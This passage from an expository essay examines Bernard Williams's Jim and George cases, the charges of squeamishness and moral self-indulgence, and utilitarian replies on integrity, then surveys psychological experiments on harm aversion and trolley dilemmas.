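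Edward asks why Smart can't count Jim's disgust with himself and say that nineteen lives outweigh it. In Jim's case he can, as the sum above shows, even if he counts all of Jim's misery at its full value. This doesn't work for the minority, because counting everything leads to their expulsion. A utilitarian could insist that real prejudice is never strong or stable enough to produce such a result, but that would be a guess about societies and wouldn't protect the minority if it were false. Otherwise he has to leave some unhappiness out of the sum, and a utilitarian of Smart's kind then has to answer Dryer.

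None of this helps Jim justify refusing, since the utilitarian tells him to shoot whether his distress counts for a little or for nothing. But it makes the squeamishness appeal less attractive. If Jim accepts it, he has to put his horror at killing a bound man in the same category as a racist's discomfort at seeing his neighbours.

### Whether the appeal only needs support

Williams's dilemma leaves out the medical student who feels faint at a dissection. She can regard her faintness as merely an unpleasant experience without being a utilitarian, because she has no moral objection to dissection. She might even be a devout Catholic who believes that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. Jim could be in the same position. If he asks himself whether he really thinks accepting would be wrong, he may find that he doesn't, and that he simply can't bear the thought of blood. He would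 then have learned something true and useful from the accusation of squeamishness without becoming a utilitarian.

Williams left some room for this when he said that the appeal can at most invite a person to consider how seriously, and for what reasons, he feels that the act is wrong. That may be worth doing, since people can easily mistake queasiness for conviction. But Jim might consider the question honestly and find his conviction as firm as before.

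Even a firm conviction can be mistaken. The prejudiced majority also have feelings that express a thought, that these people should not be living among them. Telling them that their discomfort is just an unpleasant experience would be no use, for the same reason that it is no use telling Jim. One has to show them that the thought is false. Williams's reply therefore defends a bigot against the charge of squeamishness as effectively as it defends Jim, and it doesn't show that either of them is right. Cerovac (2015) similarly argues in *Utilitarianism and Moral Integrity* that it would be very odd to defend or oppose an action on the ground that it would preserve the integrity of a Nazi officer whose moral intuitions are plainly wrong.

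Cerovac, whose example is Batman's refusal to kill the Joker, sides with the utilitarians but accepts that Williams has a point about the appeal to squeamishness. He says the problem is how to persuade people who don't already share the utilitarian outlook to disregard their moral feelings. A utilitarian needs a reason to distrust those feelings that doesn't assume utilitarianism, because repeating that they are outweighed won't persuade such people. Cerovac looks for that reason in the feelings' evolutionary origins. This debunking argument would explain why Jim should not rely on his horror, instead of merely claiming that it is only a feeling. Eckl (2025), in *Taking Our Feelings Towards Animals Seriously*, objects to a similar reliance on feeling in animal ethics, where he thinks writers have too readily treated intuitive feelings as evidence against alienating or demanding conclusions.

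Cerovac attributes a stronger claim to Williams than the reply needs. He takes Williams to be saying that moral feelings indicate what is right or wrong, and so are a source of moral knowledge. But in the passage on squeamishness, Williams says only that Jim regards his feelings as indications of what he *thinks* is right and wrong. A person's embarrassment can show that he thinks he has been rude, even if he hasn't. So an argument that such feelings are unreliable would give the utilitarian the independent support that Williams said the accusation lacked, but it would not refute Williams's dilemma.

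The support could also come from the details of the case. Someone could point out to Jim that the man he shoots will die in any event, that the captives themselves are begging him to accept, and that he would want a stranger to accept if his own brother were at the wall. These are reasons to think accepting is not wrong, and Jim can weigh them without treating his feelings as mere discomfort. If they persuade him and he still can't pull the trigger, he is squeamish by his own standards. But those reasons have already persuaded him, and "squeamish" only describes what still stops him.

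Lenman (2004), in *Utilitarianism and Obviousness*, explains why a utilitarian need not say that the right answer is obvious and that Jim therefore has no excuse for hesitating. If Daisy is in love with you, then obviously she often thinks about you. But if it isn't obvious that she is in love with you, it may not be obvious that she often thinks about you. Similarly, even if utilitarianism obviously implies that Jim should shoot, it isn't obvious that he should, because utilitarianism isn't obviously true. Lenman believes the theory is false, but he offers utilitarians this defence against people who take Jim's hesitation as evidence against it.

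The defence makes it harder to accuse Jim of squeamishness. If able people can reasonably doubt that utilitarianism is true, Jim may hesitate because he shares their doubt rather than because he is squeamish. Lenman adds that in any real case of this kind, the survival of so many people would have further consequences that nobody could foresee, so utilitarianism would give Jim no real guidance. This goes further than Williams, who took the captain's offer at face value.

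Thomas Nagel describes a real refusal of this sort in *Types of Intuition*, in the London Review of Books. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who worked in British intelligence during the Second World War, had to question a prisoner whom the French were about to shoot. The man said he would talk only if Hampshire guaranteed that he would be handed over to the British. Hampshire said he could not, and the man died without telling him anything. Another philosopher, on hearing the story from Nagel, commented drily that Hampshire had been a very poor choice for the job. Nagel leaves open whether Hampshire should have lied, and offers the story as an example of how powerful an immediate moral reaction can be. The other philosopher's remark does not show that Hampshire was merely squeamish or that he was wrong. The first charge requires showing that he had no real objection to deceiving a man who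 was about to die, and the second requires explaining why the information was worth the lie.

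## Moral self-indulgence and integrity: whether refusers care mainly about their own virtue

A critic could accuse Stuart Hampshire of moral self-indulgence, of caring more about being an honest man than about whatever the prisoner's information might have prevented. Because this charge is about his motive, Hampshire could not answer it by showing that he was calm or had reasoned carefully. A refuser who stays calm while other people suffer may even look more likely to be guilty of it.

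### Glover and the old woman's onion

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), Jonathan Glover examined the common excuse that if you don't do something, someone else will. A scientist wishes his country did no research on chemical weapons, but he takes a job doing it for this reason. Glover pointed out that a hired killer could use the same excuse. Yet he found it hard to dismiss, because he judged acts by the difference they make. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on the paper, Glover thought that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but that many acts that seem to make none have effects people overlook. A Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), appeared in the journal *Etyka*.

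One could reject the excuse by saying that some acts are simply forbidden. Glover thought the list of forbidden acts would have to be alarmingly long, and that nobody had explained why an act belongs on it. He then considered a less rigid idea from the Nobel lecture of the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave man can at least refuse to take part in lies. Lies may enter the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle.

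Someone can accept the principle without thinking that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. He can agree with the utilitarian about which outcomes are bad and add only that he won't be the one to bring them about. But sometimes his refusal will make things worse overall, and he will keep his own hands clean while other people probably suffer for it. Glover thought that anyone who gives so much weight to his own feelings or purity of character shows himself too much consideration. Williams later discussed this possessive attitude to one's own virtue.

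Glover illustrated the fault with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire. God learns that she once gave a beggar an onion from her garden, and he tells her guardian angel to hold the onion out to her and pull her to paradise. As the angel pulls, other sinners grab her, hoping to get out too. She kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers. The onion breaks, and she falls back into the lake.

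Glover did not think everyone who acts on the Solzhenitsyn principle is like the old woman. He admired Solzhenitsyn, whose defiance of the Soviet authorities did a great deal of good by encouraging others. But he warned against concluding that people act rightly just because we admire their characters. We can admire people who act on opposing principles, and we can't follow all of those principles at once.

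Glover then imagined two versions of Jim. One refuses because he can't bring himself to do it. Glover thought this Jim's horror of killing was a splendid trait that had too strong a hold on him. The other Jim explains that he read an interesting article by Bernard Williams before he left for South America, and so he understands that he should preserve his integrity even if nineteen more people die. Glover said the story of the onion applies to this second Jim.

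The joke is a little unfair to Williams, who, as Glover acknowledged elsewhere in the paper, never said that Jim should refuse. Glover's second Jim is also easy to condemn because he announces his motive. Most people who refuse to kill someone talk instead about the person they would have to kill. To accuse them of self-indulgence, a critic needs some idea of what that motive is and how to recognize it.

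### What kind of motive it is

Williams began his reply by asking what the charge could mean. If "self-indulgent" meant only that someone had moral reasons for doing what a utilitarian wouldn't do, the word would add nothing to the utilitarian's original disagreement. Utilitarians hope the word will embarrass people who don't already agree with them, so it must refer to a fault those people would also recognise.

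A person can act against the general welfare without being morally self-indulgent. Suppose a soldier thinks it his duty to go back under fire for a wounded friend. The friend is almost certainly dead, the attempt endangers the rest of the platoon, and the soldier dies. One might call him rash or foolish, but it would be odd to call him morally self-indulgent. Williams, who used a less detailed version of this case, thought this may be partly because the man sacrifices so much himself.

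A person can also be morally self-indulgent while serving the general welfare. Williams imagined someone who, for utilitarian reasons, abandons a person who depends on him. For example, he might break a promise to pay for his elderly mother's care and give the money to famine relief instead, where it saves several lives. Not everyone who did this would be self-indulgent, but one might begin to suspect him if he didn't seem to care much about the starving people either and mainly enjoyed being someone who could rise above family feeling.

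Williams argued that we shouldn't suspect a man of moral self-indulgence merely because he doesn't know the people he is helping. Someone may act honourably for the inhabitants of a town he has never visited, or work to protect future generations from radiation. The suspicion is that the man cares less about other people than about himself caring about them, and that he is moved more by a picture of himself as a virtuous utilitarian than by anybody's hunger.

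Any admirable motive can become self-indulgent. Williams contrasted a man who does something reckless out of love with one who does the same thing because he likes to think of himself as a great Tristan, the lover of Isolde in medieval legend. Similarly, a person can act from generosity or from a concern for his own generosity. The self-indulgent person thinks too much about expressing his own good qualities and too little about what is needed. He takes pleasure in having expressed them, whereas a generous person may take pleasure in how things will turn out for the person he is helping.

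The two motives can lead to different acts. Two people might visit a friend in hospital, one because the friend is lonely and the other because he likes to be known for his loyalty. Both sit by the bed, but if the friend is tired and wants to sleep, the first will probably go home, while the second may stay another hour.

Williams did not object to self-awareness in general. A generous man may know that he is generous, but he doesn't normally use "I am a generous man" as a premise when he decides what to do. Williams suggested that the man's thinking starts from something more like "I want to help". It also isn't self-indulgent to ask what a generous person would do and then do it. That may be a rather immature way to make moral decisions, but someone who does it is trying to copy a good example rather than admiring himself.

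Williams thought that utilitarians could be morally self-indulgent too. They can seem immune to the charge because they care about everyone, and each of them is only one person among billions. But he held that whether someone is a utilitarian is a separate question from whether he cares mainly about himself or about others. Someone who prides himself on being the only person in the room tough enough to shoot the captive makes the same mistake as someone who prides himself on keeping his hands clean.

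### Finding the motive in a real refusal

Motives are hard to establish, but how much a refuser suffers for refusing is some evidence of his. A man who mainly wants to feel virtuous has less reason to keep refusing as he suffers more for it. This is not conclusive, because some people will suffer a great deal for the sake of their self-image.

George's refusal of the weapons job costs him a salary he badly needs, which counts in his favour, although his wife and children share the loss without having chosen it. Jim's refusal harms him much less than it harms the captives, because he will go home, though with terrible memories. This gives us slightly more reason to suspect that Jim cares mainly about his own virtue, but not enough to conclude that he does.

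Williams argued that the words "not through me" do not express a motive at all, though they are about the speaker and an onlooker may take them as a sign that he cares mainly about his own virtue. A person who is determined not to do something himself must have some further reason for not doing it, and one has to find out what it is.

A refuser may fear pollution, feeling that killing will stain him whatever the circumstances. Williams accepted that one could accuse such a person of cowardice in a case like Jim's. Another refuser might be able to kill but be too proud to let anyone manoeuvre him into it by arranging reasons for him. Williams thought that pride alone would be a poor reason to refuse when innocent people's lives are at stake, because the refuser would be asserting himself at their expense.

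A refuser may also be unwilling to let someone else's threats dictate what he does, while having other strong objections to the act, such as a hatred of killing. He says "not through me" because he knows that he is refusing and that others will go ahead without him. He is not being morally self-indulgent. Williams thought that Glover had named the Solzhenitsyn principle well, but that "not through me" should not be regarded as a principle. Someone who hears only those words can't tell whether the speaker is frightened, proud or horrified at the thought of killing.

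Williams thought that integrity was not a motive, or even a virtue. He agreed that if it were a motive, it could only be about oneself, and concern for one's own integrity would then be self-indulgent. Generosity gives people a reason to act, and courage helps them do what they already have reason to do. A person shows integrity by acting from the motives that are most deeply his own, with the help of virtues such as courage. A doctor who keeps treating patients during an epidemic may show great integrity, but she is thinking about her patients. Williams added that nobody can teach a child integrity directly. A parent can only help the child to care about something and to develop the qualities needed to live by it.

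This answers Glover's second Jim. A man who refuses to shoot *in order to* preserve his integrity has misunderstood what integrity is. This also means Williams was not asking people to protect their integrity like a possession when he accused utilitarianism of attacking it.

### Commitments and alienation

The accusation comes from Williams's 1973 essay. He started from a fact that a utilitarian can accept. Someone who wants to make people happy needs them to want things besides general happiness, because otherwise there would be nothing in particular to give them. People want food and safety for their families, to play the cello well, and to see an end to chemical warfare. Williams called all such aims projects. "Commitments" were the projects a person takes most seriously, as what his life is about, and Williams thought one could be committed to a person, a cause, a career or even the pursuit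 of danger. A utilitarian may well find that people with commitments are happier than those without.

A utilitarian has to treat even his deepest commitment as "one satisfaction among others" and give it up when it conflicts with the utilitarian sum. That sum depends heavily on what other people happen to want. If the rival chemist were lazy, George might do no harm by refusing the job, but because the rival is keen, George is supposed to spend his days developing weapons that he has always opposed.

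Williams thought it absurd to demand this of anyone. It would alienate a man from his actions, because they would no longer come from his own convictions. He would become a channel that takes in everybody's projects and puts out the best available decision. Williams called this an attack on the man's integrity "in the most literal sense".

The complaint is that George would be giving up what he stood for because of how keen another chemist was. His misery is a separate matter. A utilitarian can count it in the sum, as he counted Jim's distress when he called it squeamishness. But if George took a drug that stopped him from minding the work, he would still be giving up what he stood for.

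Venkatesh reads this as a psychological claim that nobody can both accept utilitarianism and have commitments. On his reading, a person who accepts utilitarianism must regard each of his projects as one among everybody's, and as something to discard whenever the utilitarian calculation goes against it. A committed person cannot regard his commitment in either way. He could still give way in an extreme case. Venkatesh says that if Satan threatened to inflict untold suffering on humanity unless you abandoned a project, and you still wouldn't, you would be dangerously fanatical. But a committed person doesn't treat giving way as an ordinary option. For example, a devoted husband who might leave his wife in an extraordinary emergency doesn't ask himself every morning whether the world would be happier if he left.

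Glover doubted that people lose their integrity when they set aside some of their moral feelings. He imagined feeling revulsion at experiments on animals, then considering how important the experiments are for medical research and deciding that his first reaction was excessive. It seems right that he would keep his integrity, but he would have changed his mind by weighing one thing he cares about against another. Williams was objecting to a different procedure, in which a person counts all his moral feelings as part of everyone's total utility.

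Glover also mentioned an atheist who was brought up to go to church and still feels guilty when he lies in bed on a Sunday morning. The atheist is right to ignore his guilt, even though it may feel just like a believer's. Williams thought this kind of case was a poor model for someone like Jim. A man who has stopped believing in the Mass wants to be free of its claims on him altogether, but Jim still stands by his horror of killing, and the utilitarian wants him to keep feeling it in other situations.

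### Williams's verdicts and the captives' complaint

Williams did not think these ideas were enough to settle what George and Jim should do. He thought they made it fairly easy to see that the utilitarian answer is wrong for George. Jim's case is harder. Williams supposed that the utilitarian is probably right there, but he added that nobody can find this out just by asking the utilitarian's questions.

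Williams also asked how far a person's objection to killing people is an objection to their being killed. If Jim hates killing because he hates to see people die, then shooting one man serves what he cares about. Williams also asked how much it matters that the captives are real people standing in front of Jim, rather than possible future victims. He did not pursue either question, but both help to explain his verdicts. The people George might protect by slowing the research are unknown and may never exist. Jim would also have to do something horrible only once, while George would have to go to the laboratory every day.

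A utilitarian may still object that if George opposes chemical weapons because of what they do to people, he should want there to be fewer of them, and he can help bring that about by taking the job and doing it slowly. George might reply that his opposition was always also a decision about what he would do with his working life, not only a wish about how many weapons exist. Whether readers agree with Williams about George will probably depend on whether they find this reply natural or self-centred.

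The twenty captives could complain instead that if Jim refuses, they will die whether his motive is vanity or sincere horror. Peter Railton makes the general version of this point in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). Deontologists object when a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, uses one person to benefit others. Railton replies that for every such act, a consequentialist can point to one that a deontologist would approve and that leaves some people worse off than they needed to be.

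The captives are right that a good motive does not save them. A vain surgeon may cure a patient whom a devoted one would have killed. So even if Williams clears Jim of self-indulgence, he has not shown that Jim would be right to refuse, and he did not claim to. But the captives' complaint that Jim should have shot is about his act, and they can make it without criticizing his character.

In "War and Massacre" (1972), Thomas Nagel defends the view that there are things one must not do to people even to prevent a greater evil. Critics say that a person who holds this view puts his own moral purity ahead of other people's lives. Nagel answers that purity cannot be the basic reason against murder, because a murderer loses his purity only if murder is already wrong. So if Jim says "I won't become a murderer", he must be relying on a reason that concerns the man he would kill.

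Nagel also thought it incoherent to say that someone ought to sacrifice his moral integrity for a good enough cause, because if the cause justified the act, he would be acting rightly and would keep his integrity. On this view, a critic can't tell Jim to give up a little purity to save nineteen lives. Either shooting is justified, and Jim gives up no purity, or it is wrong for some reason that has nothing to do with keeping himself pure. Nagel used "integrity" in a more moral sense than Williams did, since for Williams a man could lose his integrity by doing what was best. Neither of Nagel's answers shows whether shooting the captive is wrong.

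### Wicked people with firm commitments

If integrity means acting from one's deepest commitments, a dedicated Nazi may have plenty of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* treats this as a serious problem for Williams's account, because people usually call someone a person of integrity as praise. Lynne McFall pointed out that nobody can say with a straight face that John was a man of uncommon integrity who let nothing, "not friendship, not justice, not truth", get in the way of making money. Mark Halfon, whose account requires a sincere effort to work out what is best, still admitted that a genocidal Nazi could in principle have moral integrity, though he thought it very unlikely.

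Elizabeth Ashford avoids this result with what she calls objective integrity, which a Nazi can't have because it requires a sure grasp of one's real moral obligations. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we would then have to deny integrity to anyone we disagreed with about morality. People often say that someone has integrity precisely when they disagree with that person. For example, one may think the Pope badly mistaken about the role of women in the Church and still call him a man of integrity. As a compromise, the encyclopedia suggests that we credit people with integrity if we find their moral outlook intelligible and defensible, even if we think it wrong.

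Williams could accept the example of the Nazi more easily than most, because he never said that acting with integrity makes an act right. But that makes it less clear why a moral theory should have to respect integrity. If utilitarianism tells a Nazi to abandon the project he has built his life around, that counts in its favour. Williams might answer that his complaint was about how a utilitarian treats commitments in general. The utilitarian weighs a mother's devotion to her child by the same method as a Nazi's devotion to the Reich, and even counts the Nazi's satisfaction as a small point in favour of the crime. The utilitarian can reply that this method does distinguish the two, because the mother's devotion usually does good and the Nazi's does terrible harm.

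George therefore can't win the argument just by pointing out that his opposition to chemical weapons is sincere and central to his life. He also has to defend it as reasonable. This shouldn't be difficult, since even the man who offers him the job isn't keen on such weapons.

### Utilitarians with integrity of their own

Many utilitarians reply that they have commitments too. Suppose George had long been a convinced utilitarian. He would take the job out of his deepest conviction, however much he disliked the work, and he would be acting with integrity. He would be alienated from what he did only if someone had talked him into acting on utilitarianism when he didn't believe in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this has been the most influential reply to Williams.

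Venkatesh agrees that a person can adopt utilitarianism as a project, and that Williams was wrong to contrast a man's own decisions with utilitarian ones as if they could never coincide. But he thinks a difficulty remains, because a utilitarian must be ready to give up everything else he cares about, including his marriage, his music and his friends, and so can have no commitment other than utilitarianism.

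Part of the answer may be that a sensible utilitarian would seldom give up a commitment. Venkatesh points out that a commitment influences what a person does for decades. Suppose George's opposition to chemical weapons would lead him to do 5 units of good a year for the next 40 years by voting, marching and arguing with people. If taking the job would end all this, the job has to do more than 200 units of good before a utilitarian should recommend it, and more still if abandoning the cause would damage George's sense of who he is. He might keep opposing the weapons while making them, but his opposition would probably weaken if he lived off the work. These considerations make a utilitarian less ready to recommend the job, but they don't remove Williams's objection, because the utilitarian is still adding up George's commitment with everything else.

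Ashford (2000), in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, argues that any valuable kind of integrity commits us to very demanding obligations in the world as it is, and that this follows from any plausible account of our obligations, including Williams's own. As Venkatesh explains her argument, every plausible moral theory requires people to set their commitments aside in an emergency, and emergencies are constant while so much extreme poverty exists alongside so much wealth. A pianist who would stop practising to pull a child out of a pond has to explain why she doesn't stop for a child she could save with a donation. Ashford concludes that our integrity is compromised at present, and she counts it as a strength of utilitarianism that it makes this explicit. She also thinks people could create a world in which utilitarian duties no longer seriously conflicted with their personal projects.

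If this reply is right, the conflict that Williams blamed on utilitarianism is due to the state of the world. But the reply assumes that we have the same duty to help a distant child as a child drowning in a pond in front of us. *Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness*, which discusses Ashford's argument, denies that a duty to rescue a particular person in immediate danger leads to a highly demanding duty to humanity in general. Even if Ashford is right about the demands, she has answered only the complaint that utilitarianism asks too much. Venkatesh, who sympathises with her, thinks Williams was also objecting to how a utilitarian has to regard his commitments, even when nobody asks him to give them up.

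Railton replied to this objection that consequentialist theories need not defeat themselves by alienating people from what they care about. According to *An Individual Reality, Separate from Oneself*, he understood alienation as a split between the rational and the emotional parts of a person. In his solution, as Cocking and Oakley (1995) describe it, a consequentialist keeps his theory in the background and visits a friend because he is fond of her, without being motivated by the general good. The theory governs the friendship only in that he is disposed to change his ways if they turn out not to be for the best.

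Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley argue that this fails, at least for friendship, because the disposition itself is a problem, as well as the motive. You might learn that an old friend, who has always seemed to enjoy your company, would drop you if he found he could do slightly more good by befriending someone else. You could believe that his affection was genuine and still feel that he was less of a friend than you had thought. A defender of Railton could reply that every decent friendship has some conditions, since most people would drop a friend who turned out to be a murderer. But they would drop the murderer for what he had done, whereas the consequentialist may drop a friend who has done nothing wrong.

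Glover himself came to give more weight to such reactions. In *Ethics and Humanity* he writes that we are appalled if a parent with only a few places in a lifeboat follows a principle of impartiality and tells his own children to wait their turn. But he also says that the hardest questions in ethics are often about finding a middle ground between trusting our intuitive responses uncritically and giving up our emotionally rooted values for an abstract theory.

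## Experiments on the aversion to causing harm

Jim might recoil from the captain's offer because he can't bear what will happen to the captive, or because he can't bear to aim a rifle at a man tied to a wall and pull the trigger. Psychologists call distress at the victim's suffering "outcome aversion" and distress at performing the act "action aversion". The two usually occur together because stabbing or shooting someone normally hurts them. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs an act that looks and feels violent but does no harm.

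### Pretend violence

Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012), in *Simulating Murder*, recruited 108 people and asked some of them to perform five simulated harmful acts. They hit a research assistant's shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a heavy replica pistol in the assistant's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. Others watched someone else perform these acts, and a last group did harmless things that took about as much effort, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife. The experimenter told everyone that the acts were pretend and would hurt nobody. Before each act, participants spent a minute thinking about it.

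The researchers measured how much each person's blood vessels tightened, a sign of unpleasant stress. They divided the person's average blood pressure by the amount of blood the heart was pumping, and multiplied by 80. Someone with an average pressure of 90 whose heart pumps five litres a minute scores 1,440. While they waited, people about to commit pretend violence scored an average of 75 above their own resting level, compared with 34 for people about to watch and 29 for people about to do something harmless. The gap was already there before anyone had performed or watched the first act.

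Outcome aversion does not easily explain this, since everyone knew that the assistant was safe. The violence may have made people picture real injuries, but the watchers should have pictured them too. Or the performers may have found it stressful to do something grotesque to a stranger because a scientist wanted them to, which neither the watchers nor the people slicing cardboard had to do. On a mood questionnaire, performers and watchers reported feeling equally bad. The researchers also lost the physical measurements of 33 people to equipment failures, mistakes and implausible readings.

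Action aversion may grow out of concern for victims. The psychologist R. J. R. Blair suggested that when a child hits someone, the victim's crying upsets the child, and that after this happens often enough, hitting itself becomes upsetting. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2025) describes this process as model-free learning, in which a person comes to dislike an action because it turned out badly before, even if he knows it would be harmless now.

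It is less clear that action aversion affects what people judge to be wrong. In an experiment with another 108 people, Cushman and colleagues measured how much each person's blood vessels tightened as they counted backwards in sevens. The researchers then asked how acceptable it would be to push someone off a sinking lifeboat to save everyone else on board. Among the 51 people with usable results, those who had reacted more strongly to the arithmetic thought pushing less acceptable. The correlation was −0.31, so differences in stress accounted for about 10% of the variation in the ratings. When the same people could answer only yes or no, the researchers found no such pattern. In the experiment with the pretend violence, the correlation was about the same, but people who had just pretended to fire a pistol in a man's face answered moral dilemmas no differently from people who had sliced cardboard.

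Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) found stronger evidence with a questionnaire. They asked people how upsetting they would find experiences such as seeing someone fall down stairs or stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. In four experiments, people's dislike of acts like the harmless stabbing predicted their condemnation of harm in moral dilemmas better than their dislike of seeing others suffer did. In a fifth experiment, the researchers varied both the unpleasantness of the act and the expected suffering, and each made a large difference to people's judgements.

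People can feel this aversion when an act is innocent, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and fail to feel it when an act is terrible. Cushman and colleagues mention signing a torture order and pressing the button that releases a bomb, neither of which feels like violence to the person doing it. So even if Jim's horror is a response to how the act feels, it doesn't settle whether shooting is wrong, because the rifle would feel the same to a murderer as to a man rescuing nineteen people.

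George's reluctance is harder to explain as action aversion. A chemist in a weapons laboratory weighs powders and writes up results, much as he would if he were working on fertiliser. He will mind the work only if he thinks about what the chemicals are for. A critic who attributes Jim's refusal to action aversion therefore needs a different explanation for George's.

### The switch and the footbridge

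Most research in this area uses two imaginary cases. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can save them by hitting a switch that sends it down another track, where it will kill one person. Most people say you should. In the other, you are on a footbridge over the track and can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger in front of it. Most people say you shouldn't, although here too one person would die instead of five. Psychologists usually call approval of the sacrifice "utilitarian" and disapproval "deontological", whatever the person's reasons.

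Most people still approve of hitting the switch when the other track loops back, so that the trolley would kill the five anyway if the one man's body didn't stop it. Hitting the switch then uses the man as a tool, just as pushing uses the stranger, so being used as a tool doesn't seem to explain why people object to pushing. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Joshua Greene and colleagues (2001) suggested that people answer differently because the thought of pushing someone to his death arouses more emotion than the thought of hitting a switch.

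In each of two experiments, nine people worked through 60 dilemmas in a brain scanner. Some dilemmas were "personal", like the footbridge case or cutting up one patient to give his organs to five others. Others were "impersonal", like the switch case or keeping the money from a lost wallet, and the rest had nothing to do with morality. During the personal dilemmas, people showed more activity in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion. In the first experiment they also showed less activity in areas linked to working memory, but the second experiment only partly replicated this result.

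Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, think these scans support much weaker conclusions than people have drawn from them. Greene and colleagues found that brain activity differed between kinds of dilemma, but not that people who approved of pushing used different parts of the brain from people who disapproved. The "emotional" areas also belong to a network that is active when people let their minds wander, and perhaps when they hold detailed memories in mind, so activity there is weak evidence of emotion.

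Greene and colleagues also timed the answers and found that people took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject it, as if they first had to overcome a feeling. But in 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the times and found that the difference disappeared when they left out a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone quickly rejected the harm.

Greene and colleagues called their conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive". They wanted to explain how people reach their answers to the two cases and did not claim to show that either answer was right.

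### Patients who feel little guilt

A scan can't show whether an emotion causes a judgement or follows from it. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) investigated this by testing six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that people need for normal social emotions. The patients' intelligence was largely intact, and people with such damage usually still know ordinary moral rules, but these six showed little empathy, embarrassment or guilt in daily life. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

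Everyone answered 50 questions of the form "Would you … in order to …?" On 13 difficult personal dilemmas, such as whether to smother a baby to save a number of people, the odds that a patient would say yes were 4.7 times the odds for a healthy person. If healthy people said yes 40% of the time, for instance, patients would say yes about 76% of the time. On eight easier personal dilemmas, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, every patient said no. The groups did not differ significantly on the non-moral questions or on impersonal dilemmas like the switch.

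So the patients had not become indifferent to right and wrong. Koenigs and colleagues suggested that without the usual emotional reaction, the patients relied on explicit rules, including the rule that one should do the most good overall. A utilitarian may find this encouraging, since the patients seem to have lost their squeamishness and kept their principles. But patients with this damage can also be irritable and quick to anger, and in a bargaining study they rejected unfair cash offers unusually often, even though refusing left them with nothing. The question "Would you?" is also about what people would do, which may not be what they think is right.

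The result has held up, though it came from only six patients. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites about ten studies that found the same tendency in patients with this damage, with other frontal brain injuries, or with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the reverse in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region better known for its role in memory. These patients approved of sacrificing someone less often than healthy people did, and skin measurements showed that the dilemmas aroused them more.

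These results link refusal to emotion but don't show whether the emotion is concern for the victim or dislike of the act. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* (2025), a study of dementia, points towards concern for the victim. Patients who were less averse to harming others also had less empathic concern and were worse at taking another person's point of view. Their aversion was unrelated to executive function, the ability to plan and to control one's thoughts, which makes it less likely that they had simply lost their self-control.

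### The people who approve of the sacrifice

In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) gave people personality tests and a set of dilemmas. Those who approved more strongly of the utilitarian options scored higher for psychopathy, for Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and for a sense that life is meaningless. If squeamishness is what stops people from choosing the greater good, one might instead have expected those who overcome it to care especially about everyone's welfare.

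A correlation like this doesn't mean that most people who would push the stranger are psychopaths. In a later study of 208 Belgian students, the correlation between psychopathic traits and approval of sacrifice was 0.24, so the traits accounted for about 6% of the variation. Enjoyment of hard thinking correlated with approval almost as strongly. Bartels and Pizarro concluded only that researchers should not treat the utilitarian answer as correct when they grade people's moral judgement. Paytas (2014), in *Sometimes Psychopaths get it Right*, defended the utilitarian answer against them. As his title implies, an unpleasant person can give the right answer, perhaps for a bad reason.

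In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested whether people who approve of sacrificing one person to save several are moved by impartial concern for others. A real utilitarian should want to give money to poor people abroad and should not favour compatriots over distant strangers. The researchers asked about attitudes like these and about how far people identified with the whole of humanity. Those who approved of the sacrifice were no more altruistic in these ways and identified less with humanity. They also tended to be more self-centred and more lenient about plain wrongdoing. When the researchers controlled for antisocial traits, they still found no link between approving of the sacrifice and altruism.

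In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane adds that ordinary people approve of a sacrifice more readily when they would personally benefit, and that their answers depend heavily on whether the victim is a foreigner or a compatriot. Neither should matter to a utilitarian. People who give a kidney to a stranger come much closer to the utilitarian ideal of caring about everybody. According to *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, these donors have more empathic concern than other people and are better at recognising fearful faces.

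The usual dilemmas may mislead us, however, because they force people to choose between two things they might care about. Someone who approves of pushing the stranger may care a great deal about the five, or very little about the stranger. In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski proposed a way to measure these two concerns separately, which they called process dissociation.

Conway, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, gives the example of a vaccine that will harm a few people but save many more. Suppose we pair this with a vaccine that will harm more people than it saves. A person who goes by consequences will accept the useful vaccine and reject the useless one, while a person who rejects all harm will refuse both. Write U for the probability that someone goes by consequences, and D for the probability that she rejects harm when she isn't going by consequences. Then

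chance of rejecting useless harm = U + (1 − U) × D

chance of rejecting useful harm = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and D follows.

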